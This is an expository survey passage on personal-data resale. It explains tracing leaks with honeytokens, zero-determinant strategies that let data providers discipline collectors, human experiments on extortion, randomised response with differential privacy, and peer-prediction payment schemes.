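Investors also knew which firm's records had leaked and still marked down its rivals, presumably because similar firms have similar weaknesses. If nobody knew the source of a leak, a rival could not show that it was innocent, and even a severe leak might bring it no new customers. Spillovers from a resale that customers notice but cannot trace could therefore be worse than this evidence suggests.

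### Tracing resold data to its source

A customer can make a leak traceable by giving each firm a slightly different version of her details. The simplest way is to use a separate email address for each. If an address she gave only to a bookstore receives an advertisement for loans, the bookstore is the obvious suspect. At least for that piece of data, she is then in the same position as a monopolist's customer, and can punish one firm without punishing the others.

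*Use And Abuse Of Personal Information* applied the same idea on a larger scale. A team of 15 students created 300 false identities and used them in one-time dealings with 188 organisations. The identities had names, email addresses, phone numbers that could take calls and texts, and demographic details that matched national averages. The students gave each organisation whatever information it would accept. Since an identity dealt with an organisation only once, the students could trace any later calls, texts or emails back to that contact.

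*CanaryTrap* (2020) applies the method to third-party apps on social networks. The researchers attach an email address to a user account, share it with an app, and watch for messages unrelated to the app's business. They call this kind of bait a honeytoken. The method needs no help from the app or the network, which is useful because a firm that resells data does not want to help. Names, phone numbers, dates of birth and photographs can also serve as honeytokens, although a customer may not want to give a doctor or a bank a false date of birth.

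A person can trace a leak to one of ten firms by giving each firm a different combination of details, even if some firms share the same version of a detail. Four details with two harmless versions each, such as a street name with or without an abbreviation, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. This works only if the culprit passes on all four details unchanged. A reseller who tidies up the spelling, or a broker who merges records from several firms, would erase the differences.

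Someone also has to watch the results for long enough. For *Why You've Got Mail* (2024), researchers signed up to the 150 most popular online services and apps and collected the emails that followed for a year, recording their source, volume, frequency and content. Among other things, they looked for signs that the services might have shared addresses with third parties. This method would miss a buyer who uses an address to build a profile but never writes to it. An email from a stranger is therefore stronger evidence that a service sold the address than a lack of such emails is that it didn't.

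Even a successful trace may lead to a group of firms rather than a single one. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) examines websites that collect the details of people interested in health products or services, so that sellers can contact them. The researchers visited 105 of these sites with a browser that recorded where the data went, and found 99 third parties receiving personal or sensitive information. At least one third party received the visitor's name on 86% of the sites, phone number on 83%, and email address on 80%. Several third parties often received the same details at once.

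On 59 of the sites, a tracking service called TrustedForm captured email addresses, phone numbers and health conditions as people typed them, even if they never pressed "submit". Another service, LeadiD, did the same on 53 of the sites. Some of the sites also put personal details in web addresses that advertising and analytics firms could read, possibly without having decided to share them.

With a unique email address, such a visitor could identify which website she had used, but not which of its partners had passed her details on. If she blames the website for leaks by any of them, it has a reason to choose its partners carefully. But each partner, like each of Yao's competing firms, could still sell her data while she blames somebody else.

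## Provider strategies that fix the collector's payoff

A provider who knows whom to punish can use a boycott to make resale unprofitable. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player in a repeated game can sometimes go further and set the other player's average payoff, whatever that player does, by using what they call a zero-determinant strategy. Computer scientists have since proposed that data providers use these strategies against collectors.

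### Setting an opponent's average payoff

Press and Dyson mostly use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), one for each possible outcome of the last round. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) study the strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which fixes the opponent's payoff at 2.

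| Last round | His payoff | Difference from 2 | Her chance of cooperating next | Change in her cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | +1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Only she cooperated | 5 | +3 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Only he cooperated | 0 | −2 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Both defected | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The last column gives the change from what she has just done (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) to her chance of cooperating next. Each change is −0.01 times the difference in the third column. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because her cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The differences must therefore average zero too, so he averages 2 per round however he plays. Her own payoff still depends on how he plays, and if he always defects, she gets only 0.75.

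She can pin him at any level between 1 and 3, the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The level is a weighted average of the two:

his payoff = [(1 − p₁) × 1 + p₄ × 3] / (1 − p₁ + p₄).

Press and Dyson prove this with matrices. Two players who react only to the last round move between the four outcomes with fixed probabilities, and each player's long-run payoff is a ratio of two determinants. One column of the determinant on top, (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), depends on her strategy alone. If she makes it equal to a chosen combination of the two players' payoffs, the determinant is zero and the long-run payoffs satisfy

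α × (her payoff) + β × (his payoff) + γ = 0,

where she picks α, β and γ, as long as her four probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Pinning is the case α = 0. She cannot pin her own payoff in the same way, since the only strategy that solves those equations is to repeat her own last move for ever.

A longer memory does not help the collector escape the fixed payoff. The provider's moves depend only on the last round, so any longer-memory strategy he uses has the same effect as some strategy that remembers only that round. Changing strategy quickly does not help him either. Part of this was known before 2012. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the paper, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak say they had known how to fix an opponent's payoff, but not about the much larger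 class of linear relations between the players' payoffs.

The best-known of those relations is extortion, in which the provider makes her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a fixed multiple, χ, of the collector's. With χ = 3, one such strategy is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The collector does best by always cooperating, which gives him 1.91 and her 3.73, more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation. A collector who only adjusts his play to raise his own payoff will end up always cooperating. One who realises that she could change her strategy may refuse, lowering both payoffs, in the hope of better terms. With χ = 1 the two surpluses are equal, and one of the strategies is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

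### Adapting the strategy to data trading

Wang and colleagues had to change the method in two ways, because the provider moves first and neither side sees the other's actions clearly. In their game, the provider always supplies data, either accurate (cooperation) or degraded (defection), and the collector either protects the data or resells them. The noise e₁ is the share of the data's value that the provider removes. The noise e₂ is the chance that the collector successfully conceals a resale, so the provider detects a resale with probability d = 1 − e₂. The provider never mistakes protection for resale.

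In the main numerical example, accurate data are worth 5 to each side. A resale adds 2 to the collector's payoff and subtracts 2 from the provider's. If the provider detects it, the collector loses 3 in reputation and she gains 3 because she can avoid later losses. The figures below use e₁ = 0.5 and e₂ = 0.8.

| Data | Collector | Provider's payoff | Collector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Protects | 5 | 5 |
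| Accurate | Resells | 5 − 2 + 3(1 − e₂) = 3.6 | 5 + 2 − 3(1 − e₂) = 6.4 |
| Degraded | Protects | 5(1 − e₁) = 2.5 | 5(1 − e₁) = 2.5 |
| Degraded | Resells | (5 − 2)(1 − e₁) + 3(1 − e₂) = 2.1 | (5 + 2)(1 − e₁) − 3(1 − e₂) = 2.9 |

The provider's probability of sending accurate data now depends on what she sent last time and whether she saw a warning. After accurate data, it is p₁ without a warning and p₂ with one. After degraded data, it is p₃ without a warning and p₄ with one. She misses a resale with probability e₂, so if she sent accurate data and the collector resold them, she sends accurate data again with probability e₂p₁ + (1 − e₂)p₂. The collector protects the data with probability q₁ if they look accurate and q₂ if they look degraded. He recognises degraded data with probability e₁, so he protects degraded data with probability (1 − e₁)q₁ + e₁q₂.

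The chance of moving from one outcome to the next is the product of the probabilities of the provider's action and the collector's. If p₁ = 0.95, p₂ = 0.11 and q₁ = 0.9, then after the collector resells accurate data, the provider sends accurate data again with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.782, and the collector then protects it with probability 0.9. The chance of returning to honest dealing is therefore 0.782 × 0.9, or about 0.70.

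She pins him by making the change in her behaviour proportional to his payoff, as before. The level is

[A(1 − p₁) + Bp₄] / (1 − p₁ + p₄),

where B is his payoff when both cooperate, and A is his payoff from reselling degraded data minus e₂ times his payoff from protecting them, all divided by 1 − e₂. In the example, B = 5 and A = (2.9 − 0.8 × 2.5)/0.2 = 4.5. With the probabilities (0.95, 0.11, 0.25, 0.01), she holds him at about 4.58. (The paper's printed formula for p₂ has a misprint, but 0.11 solves the equations behind it.)

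| Last period | His payoff minus 4.58 | Her chance of sending accurate data next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, protected | +0.42 | 0.950 | −0.050 |
| Accurate, resold | +1.82 | 0.782 | −0.218 |
| Degraded, protected | −2.08 | 0.250 | +0.250 |
| Degraded, resold | −1.68 | 0.202 | +0.202 |

Each change is −0.12 times the difference beside it. By choosing other probabilities, she can set his average anywhere from 4.5 to 5.

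### How good detection has to be

Wang and colleagues also prove that the pinned level rises with p₁ and p₄. The proof needs A to be smaller than B, which they take to follow from the order of the collector's payoffs, highest for reselling accurate data and lowest for protecting degraded data.

That order alone does not make pinning possible. If e₂ rises to 0.9, so that she detects one resale in ten, his four payoffs become 5, 6.7, 2.5 and 3.2. Their order is unchanged, but A is now (3.2 − 0.9 × 2.5)/0.1 = 9.5, far above B, so pinning is impossible. To pin his payoff, she would have to react so strongly to the few resales of degraded data she detects that p₄ would be negative.

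With these payoffs, A is less than B only if

d > 2(1 − e₁) / (5e₁ + 3).

At e₁ = 0.5, she has to detect more than 18% of resales to fix his payoff, and the numerical example at e₂ = 0.8 is close to that limit. Adding more noise can make up for poor detection, since about 6% is enough at e₁ = 0.8, but she then loses more when she punishes him. The paper's case also has an upper limit. If she detects more than a third of resales at e₁ = 0.5, he no longer gains by reselling degraded data, and the assumed order of his payoffs no longer holds.

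### From a fixed payoff to an incentive

A collector whose average payoff is fixed has no incentive to protect the data. He averages 4.58 whether he always protects them or always resells them, while the provider's average falls from 4.58 to 2.82 if he resells. Wang and colleagues recognise that the provider has to create the incentive by changing the level at which she fixes his payoff. She should raise it when he has been honest and lower it when he has not, a scheme they had already proposed for crowdsourcing.

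While the provider holds the collector's payoff at a fixed level, resale earns the collector nothing extra, so even a small reward for honesty should be enough. But that level is a long-run average. Press and Dyson advise a player who varies it to do so slowly, because she has to average over many rounds to learn how the opponent is behaving.

The delay matters when exchanges are monthly. Suppose she starts by sending accurate data and then uses the strategy that fixes his long-run payoff at 4.58. Over the first year in the example, he averages 4.94 if he always resells and 4.70 if he always protects. The gap of 0.24 is about half the distance between the lowest and highest payoffs she can set for him. It arises because he gains from her initial trust before she responds to his conduct. If she reviewed his conduct once a year, resale could easily remain his better choice.

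Press and Dyson's theory and the data-trading version both average payoffs without discounting, so a payoff in ten years counts as much as one today. Including the provider's first move adapts the equations to a collector with discount factor δ. With the payoffs in the example, she can then fix his payoff only if δ is at least 14/15, or about 0.93. If she could withhold her data, which this game does not allow, a permanent boycott would deter even a less patient collector. Reselling accurate data earns him 1.4 after the expected penalty, but carries a 0.2 probability of losing an income of 5 per period, so the boycott would deter him at any δ above 0.58. At e₂ = 0.9, where she cannot fix his payoff at all, the boycott would still deter him at any δ above 0.77.

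In the running example, the provider can fix the collector's average payoff at 4.6 per period. Suppose again that a warning follows resale with probability d = 0.3 and protection with probability f = 0.05, that the collector earns 5 by protecting data and 7 by reselling them, and that nobody discounts the future. The provider shares until she receives a warning, then withholds, and resumes sharing after each period of withholding with probability 0.575. If the collector always protects her data, she shares 92% of the time and he averages 0.92 × 5 = 4.6. If he always resells, she shares about 66% of the time and he averages 0.657 × 7 = 4.6.

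This pinning strategy is a boycott of random length that lasts 1.7 periods on average, just long enough to cancel the collector's gain from resale. The average payoff of 4.6 is also the highest that an honest collector could earn under the threat of boycotts in the same example. A provider who wants honest treatment should make the boycott slightly longer on average. If she returned with probability 0.5 instead, he would get 4.5 by being honest and 4.4 by reselling, so he would choose honesty.

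### Tying the two payoffs together

The second strategy in *Privacy-aware Data Trading* gives the collector an incentive directly. The provider enforces

her payoff − l₁ = χ × (his payoff − l₂),

where l₁ and l₂ are baselines and χ is above 1. Their payoffs then rise and fall together. He can maximise his own only by maximising hers, and hers is highest when she sends accurate data and he protects them.

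For example, with the payoffs above, the probabilities (1, 0.3, 0.2, 0) make the provider's shortfall from 5 exactly nine times the collector's. If he always protects the data, both get 5. If he always resells it, he gets 4.77 and she gets 2.90. He therefore does better by protecting the data, but only by 0.23 per period, while reselling it lowers her payoff by 2.10.

Nine is the lowest multiple that works at these values. Wang and colleagues give conditions on χ that appear to allow smaller multiples, but those conditions constrain only the average of p₃ and p₄ that applies after a resale of degraded data. That average can be positive while p₄ is negative. Better detection lowers the minimum multiple for the same reason that it widens the range for pinning.

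They call the strategy extortionate, but the provider extorts nothing in this example, because none of the four outcomes gives her a higher payoff than the collector's and so no strategy can raise her average above his. Her strategy is closer to what Stewart and Plotkin (2013) call generous in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A generous player is content with mutual cooperation, punishes defection mildly, and loses more than her opponent whenever cooperation breaks down.

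Wang and colleagues prove that the collector cannot use either strategy against the provider. In their model, he sees the current data before he acts and reacts to nothing else, so his column of the determinant contains a zero for both outcomes in which she sent accurate data. For him to fix her payoff with that column, her payoff would have to be the same whether he protected or resold those data, but resale lowers it. For him to extort her, a fixed combination of their payoffs would have to stay the same when a resale lowers hers and raises his, which is also impossible.

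The proof rules out only this method of fixing the provider's payoff, so the collector may have others. He has none in the paper's example, because she can get at least 3.6 by always sending accurate data and at most 2.5 by always degrading them. In the running example, resale harms her more than sharing benefits her. If he protects her data one time in four, at random, sharing gives her 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as withholding. If he could make her believe that he protected them slightly more often than that, she would prefer to share, and he would take most of the gains without a zero-determinant strategy, earning almost 6.5 per period instead of the 5 he gets from honest dealing.

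### What the threat costs the provider

In the paper's example, the provider lowers her own payoff in any exchange where she degrades her data, from 5 to 2.5 if the collector is honest and from 3.6 to 2.1 if he resells. If they dealt only once, she would send accurate data and he would resell them, giving her 3.6 and him 6.4. In the standard hold-up problem, by contrast, she would rather not share at all.

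If the collector keeps reselling while the provider holds his payoff at 4.58, she gets 2.82, which is 0.78 less than if she ignored the resales. He loses more, since he would get 6.4 if she gave in. But he may expect her to give in, and each can try to outlast the other. Press and Dyson argue that a player who has fixed her strategy and stopped following the game cannot be worn down. A provider could come close to this by letting a program decide when to add noise, provided the collector knew she would not switch it off.

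Her leverage also depends on whether he can treat her separately from other people. Suppose he has a million providers and must either resell all their records or none, because buyers want the whole set. Reselling accurate records earns him a net 1.4 million per period. If one provider lowers her level from 5 to 4.5, he loses only 0.5. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, a study of cooperation in groups, makes the general point that one player among many has very limited control over the others. The providers could use the strategy together, but each would do better to leave the punishing to the rest, because she would bear the loss from degrading her own data while any protection they won would benefit everyone.

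### Do such strategies spread?

In their title, Press and Dyson claim dominance over any "evolutionary opponent", meaning one who keeps adjusting his play to raise his own score. Biologists asked what would happen in a population where successful strategies multiply and meet copies of themselves. Adami and Hintze's pinning strategy does badly there. It beats Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one, by 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two pinners hold each other to 2, so Pavlov drives the pinners out. Extortioners do worse still, since two of them end up always defecting and get 1 each.

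Adami and Hintze find that players who fix their opponent's payoff can survive if they recognise and cooperate with each other. Against players who always defect, they then take over once they exceed 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, the threshold rises to 69%.

Stewart and Plotkin show that generous strategies fare much better. In a population of N players, selection cannot favour replacing a generous strategy if the opponent's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times the generous player's (about 0.51 for N = 100). In their simulations of all but very small populations, players spent over a hundred times longer near these robust strategies than expected by chance.

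The collector's shortfall in the data example is only a ninth of the provider's, so her strategy would fail that test. However, the test assumes that any player may face any other, whereas a provider trades only with collectors. The main weakness of extortion, that extortioners do badly against each other, therefore does not apply to data trading. How well a strategy does depends on the collectors it meets. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well across the full range.

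The order of moves may matter too. In *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Young (2017) examines players who move in turn, as in data trading, and finds that tit-for-tat is an efficient defence against extortion.

### How people respond

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Half faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. Against either program, students would have earned the most by cooperating fully.

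The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. Many students seem to have thought this worth the loss, since more than half said that a concern for equality had influenced them.

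In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they faced a computer. In 500-round games where students knew, the extortionate program earned 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. In 60-round games where they knew, the two programs' earnings did not differ significantly. When students did not know, the generous program earned more at both lengths.

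*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that students in the long games earned 1.70 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. People apparently resist an unfair division less when they blame nobody for it and have time to learn that resisting lowers their own earnings.

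In both experiments the program set the terms and the people adapted, whereas the data-trading proposal requires the provider to set the terms and the firm to adapt. A person using an online service also faces automated rules, set by a large organisation, and has years to get used to them. The results therefore suggest that people may put up with a collector's unfair terms, but they are weaker evidence about whether a firm would yield to a provider. A firm may care more about profit than fairness, which would make it more likely to yield, but it can also wait without much harm to itself.

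Other experiments let people choose their own strategies. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroy cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to replace a partner. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents on average, against 22.1 for powerful players who did not, while their partners got 16.1. In most data markets the collector has this power, because he can lose one of his many providers more easily than she can find another service like his.

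Extortion is harder to discourage when players are rewarded for beating their partners. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, participants could earn a €10 bonus for beating their partner. Extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them, even though, without the bonus, they earned less than generous players.

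### Later proposals

The idea of using zero-determinant strategies against resale slightly predates the noisy version. In *Solving Data Trading Dilemma with Asymmetric Incomplete Information Using Zero-Determinant Strategy*, Sooksatra, Li and colleagues (2018) designed an algorithm that lets a user persuade a service provider to cooperate, and tested it through theory and simulation.

Zero-determinant strategies have also been applied to crowdsensing, in which people's phones collect measurements for a requestor. *Blockchain and Federated Edge Learning for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Crowdsensing* (2021) uses one to make the requestor pay. One participant, the leader, ties the two sides' payoffs together, with the mutual-cooperation payoffs as the baseline, as in a generous strategy. The payment then goes onto a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, so the leader can check it.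 A provider of personal data has no comparable way to check whether a collector has shared her data.

In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026), the strategy is used by the party that receives the work, a requester dealing with a crowdsourcing worker who switches between honest and malicious behaviour. In simulations, compared with the best plan the requester could commit to in advance, the zero-determinant strategy gives the requester a higher average payoff if the worker starts out malicious and a steadier one if the worker starts out honest. The requester can decide how closely to verify each task, so it has a means of detection that the provider in the data-trading example barely has.

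## How collectors deal with withheld, noisy or false data

A collector who asks people about their health or habits usually has nothing to check the answers against. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how common AIDS is among university professors. He can pay professors to take part, but they may take the money and lie. Most earlier models of such surveys assumed that the collector could verify the data, so a participant could lie only about how much she valued her privacy.

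### Withholding, noise and lies

Suppose a collector asks 1,000 people whether they have a certain illness, and 200 of them do. If half of those who are ill refuse to answer, he gets 100 yeses, 800 noes and 100 refusals, so he knows that the true number is between 100 and 200. If the same 100 people lie instead, he gets 100 yeses and 900 noes, and nothing looks wrong. Asking more people will not help him if the same proportion lie.

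Refusing may protect a provider less than she hopes. In this example everyone who refuses is ill, so anyone who guesses the pattern learns that she is ill. Ghosh and colleagues note that if people's concern for privacy is correlated with their answers, even deciding not to take part can reduce their privacy.

A provider can also add noise openly from the start, using a method the collector knows. This protects her whatever he later does with the data, whereas in the data-trading game of Wang, Shi and colleagues, a provider degrades her data to punish the collector. With open noise, the collector cannot tell which answers are false, but he knows how many to expect and can correct for them.

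### Randomised response

The standard method is randomised response, in which each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

On average, 150 of the 200 people who are ill say "yes", and so do 200 of the 800 who are healthy. The collector gets about 350 yeses and works backwards:

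estimated number ill = 2 × (number of yeses − 250) = 200.

The noise makes the collector's estimate less accurate, because the coins do not always balance out. The number of yeses has a standard deviation of about 14, and doubling that deviation gives a typical error of 27 people. With 100,000 respondents, the typical error rises to about 270 people but falls from 2.7% to 0.27% of the total. Unlike an error caused by lying, this percentage keeps shrinking as the survey grows.

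A "yes" raises the chance that a person is ill from 20% to 150/350, or 43%. No single answer can change the collector's odds that she is ill by more than a factor of 3. Computer scientists call this guarantee local differential privacy, "local" because the noise is added before she sends her data. They measure it by a number ε, where any report is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. In this example, ε is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy, and at ε = 0 the report is pure noise.

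If people trusted the collector, they could give accurate answers and the collector could add noise once, to the published total. Each person would be as well protected against readers of the total as if she had randomized her own answer with coin flips, but the error among 1,000 people would be about one person instead of 27.

### What a distrusted collector has to pay

Some collectors may prefer noisy data. In *The Value of Privacy*, Wang, Ying and Zhang (2016) point out that a firm with no accurate records has less to protect from thieves and less to hand over under a subpoena. Google has built a form of randomised response into its Chrome browser. But people may not add the amount of noise the collector wants unless the firm gives them a reason to.

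In their model, the collector wants to learn one fact, such as whether a new product is good. Each tester has a private opinion that is right with probability θ, and chooses how much noise to add before reporting it. The collector sees only the report. Suppose, for example, that θ = 0.8, that the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a privacy loss of ε costs the tester exactly ε. Suppose also that the collector will eventually learn the truth, and promises to pay 8.89 for each report that proves right and nothing for the others.

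| Chance that she reports her true opinion | Privacy loss | Average payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (pure noise) | 0 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 3/4 | 1.10 | 5.78 | 4.68 |
| 9/10 | 2.20 | 6.58 | 4.38 |

The tester does best by telling the truth three times in four. The collector pays her 5.78 on average, more than five times her privacy loss of 1.10. Most of that payment is needed to make an honest report more attractive than a coin toss, which would earn her 4.44 and reveal nothing. If the collector could charge every tester 4.44 in advance, his average net payment would fall to 1.33, but the model rules out charges because a survey can rarely impose them.

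Wang, Ying and Zhang prove that no rule without charges can buy a privacy loss of ε for less than

g′(ε) × (e^ε + 1)/e^ε × [θ(e^ε + 1)/(2θ − 1) − 1],

where g(ε) is the cost of the loss to the provider and g′(ε) is its slope. With the figures above, this is 1 × 4/3 × 4.33 = 5.78. If opinions were right only 60% of the time, the minimum would be 14.7, because the payment would then depend more on luck and less on her honesty.

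A real collector does not know the truth when he pays, so the mechanism rewards each participant for agreeing with the majority of the others' reports. The majority is less reliable in a small group, so the reward has to be larger. With the same figures, the average payment is 16.1 per person for two participants, 8.1 for ten and 5.8 for a hundred. The excess over the minimum payment shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

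The collector can also choose how noisy the reports he buys are. To keep his chance of a wrong conclusion below 1%, he could buy reports that are truthful 75% of the time from 98 people, for a total of about 570 at the minimum price. At 85%, he would need 48 people and pay about 450, and at 95%, he would need 27 people and pay about 730. In general, one level of noise gives the best value for money, and a collector who wants more certainty should buy from more people at that level. To find that level, he needs to know how much people mind losing privacy, and the model assumes he does.

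Collectors pay more for data when people distrust them. Ghosh and colleagues study participants who trust the surveyor and so worry only about what outsiders can learn from the published result and from payments to other people. As the survey grows, each person has less influence on the result, and under some further assumptions about privacy costs the surveyor's total bill falls to zero. A distrusted collector's total bill keeps rising as the survey grows, because each report exposes its provider as much as before. The payment per person could still fall if each person's privacy cost declined as more people took part, as in a model described in *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023).

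### Rewarding truth that nobody can check

Paying people for agreeing with others is a form of peer prediction, a method Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) devised for reviews and ratings in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A reviewer can infer something from her own experience about what other people probably experienced. The scoring system treats her report as a forecast of another reviewer's report and pays her according to how accurate the forecast was. If the others are honest, she does best by being honest too.

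Suppose an app asks two users whether restaurants are noisy and pays each user 1 if their reports match. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give probabilities that fit this case. Both users find a restaurant noisy with probability 0.40, both find it quiet with probability 0.30, and they disagree otherwise. The chance that the other user agrees is 73% (0.40/0.55) for a user who found the restaurant noisy and 67% (0.30/0.45) for one who found it quiet, so neither gains by lying if the other is honest.

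They each earn 0.70 on average by reporting honestly, but would each earn 1 if they always reported "noisy". That is also an equilibrium, and it gives the app no information. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two people answer one yes-or-no question, any rule of this kind that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

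In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a remedy for cases where people answer several similar questions. Each user still earns 1 for agreeing with the other about a restaurant both visited, but she loses 1 if her report on a second restaurant matches the other user's report on a third. Since those two reports are about different places, they should match only by chance. The users do not know in advance which reports will determine the reward and which the penalty.

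| What both users do | Reward for agreement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 |
| Always say "noisy" | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |

The only other plan that does as well as honesty is for both users to report the opposite of what they found. For questions with more than two answers, Shnayder and colleagues propose rewarding any pair of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. Someone who calls a picture "joyful" could then earn a reward when another person calls it "happy". Under their rule, no strategy earns a larger reward than honesty, and answering without looking always earns a smaller one.

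The reward for honesty is small, however. If a user values the effort or privacy lost in an honest report at 1, the app has to multiply its payments by more than five. Users may also coordinate on something other than the truth. Suppose they report "noisy" for restaurants whose names begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and half the restaurants qualify. Their reports on the same restaurant always match, and their reports on different restaurants match half the time. Each user then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice the reward for honesty. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal by Gao and others to deal with this by checking a random sample of reports against the facts.

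Rewards for agreement may also discourage people whose true answer is rare. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks each person for her own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 5% will admit to a habit and 10% do, admitting it scores well. Answering truthfully gives the best expected score, even for people who believe they are in a minority. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that such schemes will be widely adopted, because the schemes are cumbersome and people are bad at judging probabilities.

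All these methods require that people's answers help predict one another. A collector can use them to check opinions of a restaurant, but not a date of birth that is unrelated to anyone else's. The more closely people's answers are correlated, the better the collector can check one person's data, but the more he can also infer about her from other people's data and the less he needs hers.

### Asking the same people again

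Repetition gives people time to learn which answers earn the most. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng (2022) proves that people converge on honesty under the rule that Shnayder and colleagues propose, given two conditions. People must adjust their behaviour only according to total past rewards and, roughly, end up always choosing whatever has earned the most. It is not enough for them to do as well in the long run as they would have done with any single fixed strategy. For example, if both restaurant users always say "noisy" under the rule with the penalty, each gets 0, but either would also get 0 by answering in any other way, so neither has a reason to change.

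Evidence on real people is mixed. According to Shnayder and colleagues, participants settled on uninformative answers in one experiment but not in another. The second experiment allowed many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same one.

Repetition also weakens the protection that noise provides. Suppose the collector asks about the illness every month and an ill person tosses new coins each time. After a year, she has typically said "yes" nine times and "no" three times. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that she is ill by 3 and each "no" divides them by 3, so the chance rises from 20% to more than 99%. She can prevent this by repeating her first noisy answer for as long as the true one stays the same. Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Pricing Data Privacy*, include the accumulated loss in the terms of the deal. In their model, the buyer uses people's data over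 several periods and compensates them for each use, and anyone may leave at the end of a period if she expects to lose by staying.

### Two exchanges between organisations

The prospect of further exchanges can make people supply better data even without a scoring rule. Two models show how, but their players are organisations that exchange data with each other, not individuals dealing with a firm.

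*Enabling Data Exchange in Interactive State Estimation under Privacy Constraints* models two operators that run connected parts of an electricity grid. Each uses its own measurements to estimate the state of its part, such as the voltages, and would make smaller errors if it also had the other's measurements. But sending data does not improve the sender's estimates and reveals more about its network. In a single exchange, each operator's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other does, is therefore to send no more than any required minimum. An operator that sends nothing still lacks complete privacy, because its neighbour's measurements already reveal something about its network.

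As in the data game, a known end means silence throughout. If the end is uncertain, they can agree on how much to share and stop for good after any breach. Suppose that sharing costs each operator 2 in lost secrecy and that the other's data are worth 5 to it. An operator that cheats saves 2 once but loses a net 3 in every later period, so it keeps the agreement if 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, or δ is at least 0.4. The general condition is

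δ > cost of the data it gives / value of the data it receives.

The paper measures an operator's loss by the extra information leaked, and the value it receives by how much the estimates improve and how much weight the operator gives to accuracy. Lopsided agreements are harder to sustain. If one operator had to accept a loss of 4 for data worth 5, its patience, δ, would have to be above 0.8. If secrecy matters so much that the loss exceeds the value, no amount of patience will sustain the agreement.

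Each operator in this model sees exactly what the other has shared, but when firms tell each other about security breaches, nobody can fully verify their reports. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) shows how a public monitor's imperfect ratings could be used to reward and punish firms. The monitor has probability d of suspecting a firm that conceals information and probability f of suspecting one that discloses everything. In the paper's two-firm example, concealment saves a firm L. If the monitor suspects only one firm, the value of that firm's future payoffs falls by L/(d − f) and the other's rises by the same amount. If it suspects both or neither, these values don't change.

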